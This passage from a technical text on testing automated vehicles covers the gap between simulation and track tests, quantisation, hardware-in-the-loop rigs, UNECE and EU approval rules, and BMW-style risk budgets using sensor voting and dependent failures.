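| Unsafe 2 | 1.9 m | 1.6 to 3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.1 m | 7.2 to 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.8 m | 3.4 to 14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.9 m | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.5 m | 2.8 to 8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 6.0 m | 6.4 to 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision with the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe. Simulation was useful for choosing tests, since the cases that were unsafe in simulation failed on the track about nine times as often as those that had passed.

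The 93.3% is much weaker evidence of safety. Even if the 15 runs were independent, one failure among them would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. The runs also cover only five cases, all from one junction. The team left out one group of unsafe cases with late pedestrians because they were hard to reproduce with the track equipment.

Matching verdicts can also have different causes. In one run of the first unsafe case, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another run of the same case, Apollo detected the dummy but alternated between giving way and driving on. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, one to perception and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

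To measure the remaining gap between simulation and track, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with good position data, entered the measured timing into the simulator and simulated each run five times. Averaged over the whole drive, the simulated paths differed from the real one by about 0.9 to 1.4 metres and from each other by 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The largest deviations between simulated and real paths were 5 to 11 on a scale that treats one metre and one second as equal. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight slope properly. The team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

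Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest treating a verdict as unresolved if a plausible error in the simulator could change it. In the worst run, the simulator overestimated the smallest distance by 3.9 metres. The five cases that passed in simulation had margins of 1.6 to 3.5 metres, so none would count as a clear pass under this rule.

### From a virtual car to a small physical one

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella made a cheaper comparison, between a one-sixteenth-scale car and its virtual twin. The car had to stay in its lane on a closed track without traffic. They tested three networks that steer from camera images, including Chauffeur, which Ul Haq and colleagues also used in their comparison of open-loop and closed-loop tests.

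The networks' predicted steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in the two environments, but the cars' paths differed noticeably. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have made the simulator seem more accurate than it was.

Stocco and colleagues then disturbed the images in 642 simulations. With ordinary corruptions, failures were more frequent and more severe on the physical car than in the simulator. With adversarial changes, failures were more frequent and more severe in the simulator, and they did not correlate with those on the physical car. The simulator therefore gave false confidence about ordinary corruptions and false alarms about adversarial changes. A single overall accuracy figure would have hidden both errors by averaging them.

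They could also halve the number of physical tests by using each network's uncertainty in the simulator to choose which tests to run. To estimate this uncertainty, they had the network process the same image many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off. If the answers varied widely, the network was uncertain.

The physical measurements were partly estimates, because the small car couldn't measure its position on the track. Another network estimated the position from the camera images, after being trained on simulated images that software had made to look real. A small car at low speed also differs from a full-size one in weight, tyres and braking, so the results support conclusions about the method more than about real traffic.

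### What is real in a test

The terms "simulation" and "real test" are too coarse for many set-ups, because a real car can brake for a virtual pedestrian and a simulated car can process real images. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore describe a test in six parts and record for each whether it is real, simulated or something in between. Here is how the description would apply to three versions of the van scenario:

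| Part | Simulation on an office computer | Real car, virtual pedestrian | Test track with a dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road and weather) | simulated | real | real |
| Actors (other road users) | simulated | simulated | physical dummy |
| Perception (sensors and their data) | simulated | real images with an added pedestrian | real |
| Localisation (the car's own position) | simulated | real | real |
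| Actuation (steering, brakes, motion) | simulated | real | real |
| Control (computer and driving software) | real software, different computer | real | real |

With a table like this, a reviewer can quickly tell what a result can't support. The virtual pedestrian in the middle column is fine for testing the brakes, but passing that test is weak evidence that the camera would detect a real person stepping out of the van's shadow.

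Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the description to 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, and classified each study's proposed method separately from the reference it used for comparison. Of these studies, 179 propose a way to reduce the reality gap and 56 only measure it. In 55 studies, the reference used a real scene, real sensing and real control of the car, and 50 of those involved a physical vehicle or other hardware.

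They also sorted the measurements into families, four of which bear on the gap: sensor and perception data (107 studies), driving behaviour (96), vehicle dynamics (37) and safety outcomes (34). Only 61 studies report measurements from at least two of these families, nine from at least three and three from all four. Just eight report how often the system passed or failed, or how often it had to hand over control. Most published work therefore can't show whether more realistic images make test verdicts more trustworthy.

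One family of measurements can be enough for a study with a narrow purpose. For example, no braking test is needed to show only that simulated lidar points resemble real ones. Even a study that measures images, paths and collisions may not show that errors in the images cause errors in the collision results. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies establish that link. Their review covers only peer-reviewed publications in English since 2018, and carmakers may have done more thorough comparisons that they never published.

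Some researchers run the same tests in several simulators. This can expose a fault that exists in only one of them, but matching results can still be wrong. For example, if two simulators both leave out the delay in the brakes, both will give a stopping distance that is too short.

### What regulators and test bodies expect

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international forum for vehicle regulations, has guidelines on assessing automated driving that also cover virtual test tools. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. For example, a team that has matched its simulator to track tests at 20 to 40 km/h on a dry road needs further justification before using simulated results for 60 km/h in the rain.

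Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings of new cars, combines a check of the simulation model with physical tests. Its procedure permits idealised perception, meaning the simulated car may receive perfect information about the objects around it. This is reasonable for assessing how a car brakes or steers once it has detected a pedestrian, but a good result is no evidence that a learned detector would find the pedestrian.

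For a team that wants an assessor to accept its simulated results, a credible file would contain at least:

- the claim that the simulation supports, and the parameter ranges for which it holds;
- the matched real runs, including those that disagreed, with both kinds of error counted separately;
- the largest acceptable difference between simulated and real results, fixed before the comparison;
- the versions of the simulator, the sensor models and the driving software.

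The last item matters because the evidence can become outdated. A flaw in the simulated images that did not affect the old network may affect the retrained one, and a simulator update may make rain more realistic but shadows less so. Repeating every comparison after every change would take a lot of work. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods that identify which comparisons a change affects, but how much testing such methods can safely save is still unknown.

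### Do scenario tests add up to a case for safety?

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on automatic verification, objects that developers count real or simulated miles without a sound theory of which situations those miles cover. Without such a theory, nobody can tell whether a billion simulated miles tested many different situations or mostly repeated the same easy motorway driving.

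The objection is strong against claims about the whole vehicle. If the simulator gives every wet road too much grip, all the runs in the rain share that error, and more runs will not reduce it. Scenarios chosen for their difficulty also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, just as hand-picked images can't.

Defenders of scenario testing can reply that the alternatives are worse. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers takes hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. A software change can require new evidence. A complete proof is impossible for a network whose requirement nobody can write down exactly. Testers who use a logical scenario at least list its parameters and ranges openly, so a critic can point to a missing one, which a mileage figure doesn't allow. The track tests by Fremont and colleagues also showed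 that a modest simulator can lead testers to real failures within days.

This reply justifies using scenario tests to find failures. It doesn't show that a set of scenarios is complete, and a better search algorithm can't show that either. VerifAI found the problem with the orange vehicle only because someone had included vehicle colour among the things to vary.

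## Testing on the target hardware and in the vehicle

Simulations usually run on office computers or in data centres. The car's computer has less power to spare, gets hot in summer and has to run many other programs. Developers have to convert a network before it can run there, and the conversion slightly changes its outputs. The team must therefore test whether the converted network still meets its requirements, whether its outputs arrive in time and whether the rest of the car responds to them properly.

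### What changes on the vehicle computer

Developers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers, but many vehicle chips work fastest with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. The conversion, called quantisation, divides each number *x* by a step size *s* and rounds the result to a whole number *q*. The network then calculates with a rounded value in place of *x*:

$$q=\operatorname{round}(x/s),\qquad \hat{x}=s\,q$$

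To choose the step size, developers run the network on a set of calibration images and record the range of values in each layer. Suppose one layer's values lie between −6.35 and 6.35, and the step is 0.05. A value of 1.234 is then rounded to 25 steps, or 1.25. Such small errors largely cancel out. But a value of 9 lies outside the range, so the conversion cuts it to 6.35. If large values occur mainly in low sun and the calibration images include no low sun, the converted network performs worse than the original in low sun.

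The compiler, which translates the network into instructions for the chip, merges layers and changes the order of additions. The order matters because computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first, because it can't store 100,000,001 exactly, and 1 if it subtracts first. In a network, the effect is normally tiny. Mistakes in pre-processing can do more damage. For example, if the vehicle's software swaps the red and blue values, stop signs are blue in the images the network receives.

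At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 1.4 metres during every 100 milliseconds of delay. The software therefore has to correct each position for the distance driven since the camera took the image.

Heat makes delays worse, because chips slow down to avoid overheating. Suppose the camera delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds, and the network takes 70 milliseconds to process it when the chip is cool but 120 when it is hot. If the hot chip processes every frame in order, it falls another 20 milliseconds behind with each one, and after ten seconds its outputs are about two seconds old. Always processing the newest frame is safer, but it skips one frame in six. A network that detects the sign in 95% of the frames it processes detects it in only 79% of the frames the camera records. SR1 doesn't specify whether skipped frames count, so the tester has to settle this with the safety engineers.

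### Comparing the two versions frame by frame

Engineers of conventional software call such a comparison a back-to-back test. *Adaptive functional testing for autonomous trucks* (Elgharbawy, Scherhaufer et al., 2019) describes how engineers at Daimler give the same inputs to a software model and to the code generated from it. A major cause of differences is the scaling of variables to make the code more efficient, which is closely related to quantisation. The engineers allow a tolerance in time for the operating mode that the software requests and a tolerance in value for the truck's acceleration. A tolerance in time suits the mode because it can switch a few milliseconds late but can't be slightly wrong.

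In the truck example, a program searches for inputs that reach every branch of the model. A neural network has hardly any branches, so the tester has to use images instead:

1. Choose whole approaches to stop signs, including rare conditions, and leave out the calibration images. Feed identical files to both versions, starting before the pre-processing.
2. Run the converted version twice to measure how much its answers vary anyway.
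3. Compare the original network with the quantised one on the development computer, then compare the quantised one with the compiled version on the vehicle computer. This shows which step caused a difference.
4. Match the boxes from the two versions, and record every change in confidence and position and every sign gained or lost.
5. Group the lost detections by approach, and check whether the vehicle still gets as many detections as it needs.

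An invented example shows why the last step matters. The tester runs the original and converted networks on 57,000 frames from 1,000 approaches. The original network misses the sign in 2,565 frames, or 4.5%. The converted network loses 250 of those detections the original made and gains 150 others, so it misses 4.7%, which is still within the 5% that SR1 allows. Of the lost detections, 210 are single frames of distant signs, each in a different approach, and each loss delays the response by at most a tenth of a second.

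The other 40 all come from one approach in low sun. That approach has 57 frames, so at most 17 detections remain, and the decision component needs 20. So the car drives through the junction, even though the overall miss rate has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. If the difference first appears in the quantised network, the developers can add low-sun images to the calibration set and repeat the comparison.

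Even after the frame-by-frame comparison, the team should run the statistical test on the verification set with the converted network, because this is the version that will run in the vehicle. At 10 frames a second, 57,000 frames take only 1.6 hours on the vehicle computer. The comparison needs different images, since developers will use its results to adjust the conversion. Formal proofs about the original network apply to the converted network only if the verification tool modelled the same 8-bit arithmetic.

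### The parts of a hardware-in-the-loop rig

A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rig makes the vehicle computer behave as if it were in a moving car. A typical rig has these parts:

- The vehicle computer under test runs the same software as in the car.
- A real-time computer calculates the motion of the car and the other road users, often a thousand times a second, and has to finish each step before the next begins.
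- A graphics computer or a set of sensor models turns the simulated scene into images, lidar points or radar signals.
- A sensor interface delivers these data to the vehicle computer through a screen, a cable or the car's data network.
- Simulated control units send the messages that the engine, brakes and steering would send. Without them, the vehicle computer reports a fault and switches its functions off.
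- Electrical switches can cut or short-circuit individual wires.
- A recorder stores all signals with a common clock.

In a closed-loop test, the braking command goes back to the real-time computer, which slows the simulated car and so changes the next image. Every part of the loop has to run in real time, which limits the detail of the simulation. In *Measurable Safety of Automated Driving Functions in Commercial Motor Vehicles*, Elgharbawy (2023) therefore uses sensor models that imitate a sensor's typical effects instead of calculating its physics in full. Such a model can be accurate enough to test brake timing but too crude to test a learned detector.

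### Three ways to feed the camera

Elgharbawy and colleagues used two of the common methods. In an open-loop test, they fed recorded video into a truck's camera unit with its optics removed. The old software had misplaced and then lost an oncoming vehicle, so they ran the new software on the same recording to check whether the fault was gone. In a closed-loop test, they placed a complete camera unit in front of a flat monitor that showed a simulated lane change. They compared the unit's measurements of sideways speed and distance to the left lane marking with the simulator's true values.

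The third method leaves out the images and gives the driving software a finished list of objects.

| Method | What it exercises | What it bypasses | Artefacts it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming a screen | lens, image sensor, exposure control, network, driving software | windscreen, real depth, real range of brightness | flicker, stripes from the pixel grid, blur at close range, screen delay |
| Injecting raw sensor data | pre-processing, network, driving software | lens and image sensor, and often exposure control | missing or unrealistic noise, wrong time stamps, traces of video compression |
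| Injecting object lists | decision and braking software, often tracking | all sensors and the network | objects that are too accurate, too complete or too punctual |

For the stop-sign network, injecting raw data is usually the best choice, because the network processes every image and no screen can distort the result. Filming a screen is worth the extra work when the camera itself is in doubt, for example if its exposure control may react too slowly at the end of a tunnel. But no ordinary monitor is as bright as low sun, so passing a test on the screen is weak evidence that the system can handle glare. A stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two views, would measure the distance to the monitor instead of the distances in the scene it shows.

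Injecting object lists is suitable for testing the braking software. The tester should add realistic errors to the list, such as missing frames and positions that jump by a metre, because a perfect list only tests what the car does when its perception makes no mistakes.

A team can measure the artefacts by feeding the network the same recorded drive twice, once through the screen and once as raw data. If the network first detects a sign at 70 metres with the raw data but at 55 metres with the screen, the rig probably causes the 15-metre loss.

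### Checking timing and injecting faults

A timing test measures the delay between something appearing in the image and the braking command leaving the vehicle computer. The average delay is of little use because rare slow frames barely change it. If the delay is normally 180 milliseconds but one frame in 1,000 takes 600, the average is still about 180. At 10 frames a second, however, a slow frame occurs every 100 seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels 8.3 metres during the 600-millisecond delay.

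The tester should set a limit on the delay and then try to create the conditions that cause the longest delays. The test should include crowded scenes, which take longer to process if the tracking software has to handle each object separately. The tester should also run all the other programs that share the computer and heat the computer in a chamber until its temperature stops rising. The test rig adds its own delay, which the tester has to measure and subtract. For example, a monitor that refreshes 60 times a second can show an image 17 milliseconds late.

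Fault injection tests what happens when something breaks, which is the concern of ISO 26262. A cut camera cable is easy to detect because data stop arriving, but a frozen image is harder. If the camera keeps sending the last picture of an empty road, the network correctly reports an empty road in every frame while the car approaches a pedestrian. A counter in each frame reveals the fault if a program checks it.

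Memory faults can change the network's weights. If an 8-bit weight is 3, flipping its first bit turns it into −125. The tester can flip bits deliberately to check whether the computer's memory protection detects the errors.

The tester should set a pass criterion for each fault before the test, such as "the computer detects the frozen image within 200 milliseconds and brings the car to a safe stop". The tester should also vary when the fault occurs, since a camera failure on an empty road is much less dangerous than one just before a junction.

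### Ten rigs and 240 hours

A rig can't run faster than real time, because the vehicle computer needs its inputs at the same rate as on the road. Ten rigs running nonstop therefore provide at most 240 hours of driving a day, and resetting them between runs reduces this further. Ordinary simulation can run on thousands of computers at once.

This is enough for many purposes. Ten rigs can replay 10,000 difficult approaches of 20 seconds each overnight, in less than six hours. At 40 seconds each, the 195 combination tests that Tuncali and colleagues ran for their pedestrian scene would take one rig about two hours, but their full grid of 2.7 million runs would take ten rigs four months.

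A team can sensibly search for failures in ordinary simulation and use the rigs for tests that depend on the hardware. It should also repeat a random sample of the simulated runs on the rigs, including some that passed easily. If the verdicts from the rigs and the simulation differ, the team has to find out why before it relies on the other simulated results.

### From the rig to the road

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car brakes and steers while a computer supplies virtual traffic. The test can show whether the car meets requirements on its motion, such as its stopping distance from 40 km/h after the braking command. It should also validate the vehicle model used in the HIL rig.

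Real braking also tilts the camera. Suppose a camera 1.3 metres above the road estimates a pedestrian's distance from where their feet appear in the image. If the car's nose dips by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, a pedestrian 16 metres away seems 20 metres away. A rig reproduces this error only if its vehicle model passes the dip on to the graphics computer. A car strapped to a roller bench may not dip as it does on a road, so a track is better for this test.

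A track test with a physical dummy can show whether the complete car detects the dummy and stops in the staged conditions. It should also confirm two earlier results, the distance at which the network first detects a pedestrian and the total delay measured on the rig. Track testing can't establish a low failure rate. By the zero-failure formula, even 59 successful runs show only that the car fails less than 5% of the time, and Fremont and colleagues completed only about 25 runs in half a day.

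Engineers have to test on public roads to find out how often a function reacts when it shouldn't, because nobody can stage every shadow, plastic bag and advertising board that might make a car brake. They can start with the function disconnected from the brakes and record each time it would have braked. Road tests should also confirm the operational profile used to derive the requirement, such as the number of stop signs per 1,000 miles. They can't show how the car handles a child running into the road, because nobody may stage that in traffic and it rarely happens by chance. They also take a lot of driving. Elgharbawy and colleagues mention 2 million kilometres for current driver assistance systems.

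### Emergency braking at every level

The pedestrian behind the parked van can serve as an example for all these tests. As in the simulated run, the car drives at 40 km/h, the pedestrian comes into view 16 metres ahead, and the gap must stay above half a metre. The delays for the later tests in the following table are invented, and the distances are calculated from them with the same braking as before.

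| Test | New finding | Total delay | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | none | 0.50 s | 14.4 m | stops 1.6 m short |
| HIL rig with raw images | the network needs 40 ms longer on the vehicle computer | 0.54 s | 14.8 m | stops 1.2 m short |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | the brakes respond 60 ms later than in the model | 0.60 s | 15.5 m | stops 0.5 m short, just enough |
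| Track with a dummy | the network detects the dummy one frame later | 0.70 s | 16.6 m | hits the dummy at about 10 km/h |

None of the three extra delays would cause a collision or break the half-metre rule alone, but together they turn a comfortable pass into a collision. A team therefore has to feed each measured delay back into the earlier simulations instead of approving each level separately. Injecting object lists into the rig would have hidden the extra 40 milliseconds, because the network would not have been running.

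The developers could regain a tenth of a second by having the function brake after one fewer detection. On the track, the car would then stop half a metre short again. But suppose they also drive 5,000 kilometres on public roads with the function disconnected from the brakes, and find that it would have braked four times for no reason. A driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year would experience this about once a month. Only the road test shows that the change causes too much unnecessary braking.

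For a self-driving car, slowing down beside parked vans is a better remedy. At 35 km/h and with the full delay of 0.7 seconds, the car stops 2.4 metres short. An emergency-braking assistant doesn't choose the speed, so it may be unable to prevent this collision. Some systems, such as the one in the trucks that Elgharbawy and colleagues describe, lose further time by warning the driver first. Here the car reaches the pedestrian's path after 1.4 seconds, so with a one-second warning followed by the original half-second delay, it would not brake before the impact.

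### What approval authorities ask for

For self-driving vehicles, the UNECE forum recommends a multi-pillar approach of manufacturer audits, virtual tests, track tests, road tests and monitoring after the sale. EU Regulation 2022/1426 puts this approach into law for fully automated vehicles such as urban shuttles. *Tests and Audit Requirements* (Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues), a report from the French research project PRISSMA, summarises the version of the regulation published in August 2022.

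Under that version, simulation alone is never enough for approval. The authority or its technical service has to conduct or witness physical tests, and it defines the test programme to cover variations within the ODD. Track tests cover lane keeping, lane changes, collision avoidance, following another vehicle, and vehicles that cut in or reveal a stationary obstacle by changing lanes. The car must also not brake hard for an object it can safely drive over. Road tests cover different road layouts, parking, and the response to traffic rules and road infrastructure.

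Emergency braking for the pedestrian should therefore be tested on the track and stopping at stop signs on the road. A few witnessed approaches can show that the car obeys an ordinary stop sign, but they provide almost no evidence that it misses fewer than one in 5,000, the limit in the earlier illustration. That claim depends on the manufacturer's own tests, which the authority examines in the audit. The regulation's preamble, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, gives the complexity of the systems as the reason for requiring such documentation.

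Régnier and colleagues point out that none of the performance requirements mentions AI. But the manufacturer's documentation has to explain how any AI algorithm works and how the manufacturer verified it. Another PRISSMA report, *Evidence to Be Provided on the Development Process* by Marliere, Habib and colleagues, argues that performance tests alone don't prove safety, and makes the manufacturer responsible for covering all relevant situations. In the audit it outlines, two people spend three to four days on the examination itself, and a manufacturer that scores below 80 has to start again. Two people can check in that time whether the manufacturer followed a sound process and inspect selected results, but they can't review tens of thousands of labelled images.

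After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events immediately and, within one month, any other events that need a remedy. It must also show in a yearly report that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the assessment made before their sale. For the stop-sign network, the manufacturer would compare the rate of missed signs in service with the rate in the verification test, which requires a way to find the signs that the network missed. It could check detections against a map of known stop signs or review recorded drives later.

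### The UN regulation in late 2026

The UNECE forum approved worldwide rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The rules require an audited safety management system, credible test environments, a data recorder in the vehicle and continuous monitoring, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. As with Hawkins's haze test, a manufacturer can't show this without measurements of human drivers.

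The draft UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is still pending in late 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries of the relevant agreement six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects the EU to build the regulation into its own approval system soon after the forum's vote. A parallel technical regulation, GTR No. 26, serves countries with other approval systems.

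The drafts of the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case (the manufacturer's structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, a co-chair of the working group explained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The disadvantage is that two authorities may judge the same evidence differently. But manufacturers could tune their software to a short list of fixed tests, and no such list could cover every system and every ODD. Inside Global Tech expects authorities to audit whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers the conditions the vehicle can reasonably be expected to meet.

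The working group already plans at least two rounds of amendments to both regulations, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to the mandate it has requested (published by GlobalAutoRegs).

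## Combining the results into a claim about the vehicle

Before selling an automated car, a carmaker has to show that the whole vehicle is safe enough, which is a claim about how often people get hurt. None of the tests described so far measures that. Component tests count missed signs, and track tests count successful stops in a few staged scenes. The obvious alternative is to drive the finished car long enough for its accident record to show whether it is safe enough.

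### Why road mileage alone is not enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock examined this idea in *Driving to safety* (2016). In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) cite Kalra and Paddock and similar studies to put the necessary distance at millions or even billions of miles, because such accidents are rare.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented accident record in which human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or one severe or fatal injury every 6.7 million hours. By the zero-failure formula, a team would need about 20 million hours without such an injury to show, at 95% confidence, that its system is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 23 years to cover those hours. Showing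 the same for deaths alone would take them about 340 years.

Even a system twice as safe as the human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing the 20 million hours without a severe injury. Every software update also changes the system under test, so the team couldn't simply add the hours driven after an update to the earlier total.

Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap" and describe how BMW avoided it for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In this Level 3 system, the driver may look away from the road but has to take over when the car signals. BMW's engineers and their co-authors measured how often and how badly each component errs, then calculated how those errors affect the vehicle. They warn that their examples sacrifice realism for clarity, especially in the numbers, so the figures below illustrate the method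 and aren't BMW's real results.

### A risk budget for each hazard

The calculation starts with a limit for the whole vehicle. Werling and colleagues require a "positive risk balance", meaning that the system must cause fewer injuries of each severity than human drivers do, with a safety factor on top. They then divide this budget among the hazardous scenarios. For a short event, such as an obstacle suddenly coming into view, the rate of injuries per hour is:

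$$\lambda_{\text{injury}}=\lambda_s\,p_b\,p_c\,p_i$$

Here λ<sub>*s*</sub> is how often the scenario occurs per hour, *p<sub>b</sub>* the probability that the car reacts wrongly, *p<sub>c</sub>* the probability that a collision follows, and *p<sub>i</sub>* the probability that the collision causes an injury of the given severity.

Some hazards need no safety measure. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead six times in a billion hours. If the car never reacts and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, severe injuries occur 0.6 times per billion hours. That is 0.4% of the 150 severe or fatal injuries that human drivers cause over the same time, so the team can accept the risk.

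In another scenario, the vehicle ahead steers around a stopped vehicle that juts into the lane. This happens about once every 50 hours. If the car never reacted and a tenth of the collisions were fatal, there would be two deaths per 1,000 hours. To stay within a budget of one death per billion hours, the car may fail in at most one in two million encounters. Nobody can stage millions of encounters on a test track, so the team has to show this another way.

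A team can also change the product. In one example, automatic lane changes would require an unrealistically low failure rate from the planned sensors, so the developers leave the feature out.

### Three sensors and a vote

For the blocked lane, Werling and colleagues use a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own detection software. The car brakes when at least two of the three request it, so a single sensor can't cause emergency braking by detecting a phantom obstacle or prevent it by missing a real one.

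They work through the effect of this vote for a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. For a sensor with *k* misses in *n* encounters, they estimate the miss rate as:

$$\hat p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This estimate is the average miss rate given the data, assuming every rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand. It is above zero even for a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters. The estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.

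The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors' misses are independent, the probability of this is:

$$p=p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3$$

The last term corrects for overcounting the case in which all the sensors miss, which each of the three products includes. The products add up to (2 + 3 + 6)/1,002², or about 1.1 in 100,000, and the correction hardly changes this. A team that tested the car as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops in a row to get the same estimate. Looking inside the system therefore reduces the number of encounters needed by a factor of 100.

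The figure of 1.1 in 100,000 is an average, whereas the figures calculated earlier for the stop-sign network were upper bounds. With the 95% upper bound for each sensor, the formula gives 6.2 in 100,000. A black-box test would still need about 48,000 failure-free stops to show a rate that low.

A later example in the paper prints the same three estimates as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, but the fractions beside them give 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. Because the voting formula multiplies miss rates, understating each one tenfold would make the car look 100 times safer.

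### Misses that coincide

The result of the vote depends on the sensors missing different pedestrians. Suppose instead that the second sensor also misses one in ten of the pedestrians the best sensor misses. The best sensor misses about one pedestrian in 1,000, so both sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 10 of 100,000 encounters. Adding the other combinations of misses brings the car's failures to 11 in 100,000 encounters, ten times the original estimate.

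The 1,000 encounters can't rule this out. If joint misses occur once in 10,000 encounters, there is a 90% chance of seeing none in 1,000. To show at 95% confidence that they are rarer than that, the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss. To show that they are as rare as 1.1 in 100,000, it needs about 270,000, so it could just as well run the black-box test. The saving comes almost entirely from the assumption of independence. The best sensor also had no misses in the sample, so the team can't tell from the data whether its misses coincide with those of the other sensors.

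The same problem arises with stop signs. In an invented example, a car stops if its camera detects a sign or its map shows one. The camera misses 2% of signs, and the map lacks 1%. If these errors are independent, the car misses one sign in 5,000, which is the limit in the earlier illustration. But the signs that a map lacks are often temporary ones at roadworks, where barriers and lorries may hide them. If the camera misses 10% of the signs that the map lacks, the car misses one sign in 1,000.

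Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis. Their design reduces dependence by using sensors with different physical principles and training each sensor's network on separately collected data. They acknowledge that these measures can't remove dependence completely. For example, radar and lidar software can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background.

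A Bayesian network represents the remaining dependence. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its causes. For example, rain has one arrow to detection distance and another to road grip, so in the simulation, a car that detects an obstacle late because of rain also tends to need longer to stop.

For complete misses, the team splits the data by the shared cause and estimates a miss rate for each group. Suppose three sensors each miss 0.2% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same obstacle in 1.2 of 100,000 encounters. But suppose the sensors miss only stationary obstacles, which make up 5% of all obstacles, so that each sensor misses 4% of the stationary ones. Even if the misses are independent within that group, at least two sensors miss the same obstacle in 23 of 100,000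 encounters overall, nearly 20 times as many.

Splitting leaves some groups with little data, because 1,000 encounters would include only about 50 stationary obstacles. It also works only for causes that somebody has thought of. The handling of dependent failures remains the weakest part of the method. Werling and colleagues mention standard models for them, but point out that failures are too rare to estimate how strong the dependence is.

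Detection distances can help because every encounter provides one, whereas misses are rare. If two sensors often detect obstacles late in the same encounters, a team can notice this long before it sees both sensors miss the same obstacle. Werling and colleagues include such correlations in their model when the known causes don't explain them. But two sensors whose late detections are unrelated could still share a rare cause of complete misses.

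### Finding the causes by experiment

To find out which conditions affect a sensor, Werling and colleagues recommend planned experiments on a test track. In their example, a team tests four factors that might change the distance at which a sensor detects the vehicle jutting into the lane: the vehicle's sideways offset, its orientation, rain, and the speed of the approaching car. Each factor has a low and a high setting.

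The team first changes one factor at a time while keeping the others low, running each of the five settings 20 times for a total of 100 runs. Offset and speed matter, while orientation and rain appear not to. The team then tries all 16 combinations of the four factors, six times each. These 96 runs show that orientation also matters and that its effect depends on speed.

Because Werling and colleagues generated the results from a formula, we can see why the first experiment missed this:

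$$y=3+x_1-2x_2+3x_3-2x_2x_3+\text{noise}$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is the offset, *x*<sub>2</sub> the orientation and *x*<sub>3</sub> the speed, with −1 for low and +1 for high. At low speed, the last term becomes +2*x*<sub>2</sub> and cancels the −2*x*<sub>2</sub>, so orientation has no effect. At high speed, the two terms add up to −4*x*<sub>2</sub>, but the first experiment missed this effect because it never changed the orientation at high speed. Similarly, a team that tests glare only on dry roads could miss its effect on wet ones.

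The team records the sensor data during the runs, so it can replay them through each new version of the software.

### Simulating the whole chain

Once the team has a distribution for every variable, a computer can simulate the scenario many times. For the blocked lane, each run draws the obstacle's type (car or truck) and position, the speed of the approaching car, and a detection distance for each sensor. The approaching car responds when the second of its three sensors detects the obstacle, so it responds at the second-longest of the three distances.

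Suppose the sensors detect the obstacle at 60, 22 and 15 metres, and the car is travelling at 60 km/h. The car responds at 22 metres. With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h. At 40 km/h, it would stop in time. An injury model based on accident data turns each collision speed into a probability of injury.

After 100,000 runs, Werling and colleagues estimate 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 per million hours. The human drivers in the example cause 0.15 per million hours, so the rate from this scenario alone is more than seven times the budget for the whole vehicle.

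The team then uses sensitivity analysis to find which variables cause most of the risk. The main one is the car's own speed, because at higher speeds the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more distance to stop. More accurate brake control would hardly reduce the risk.

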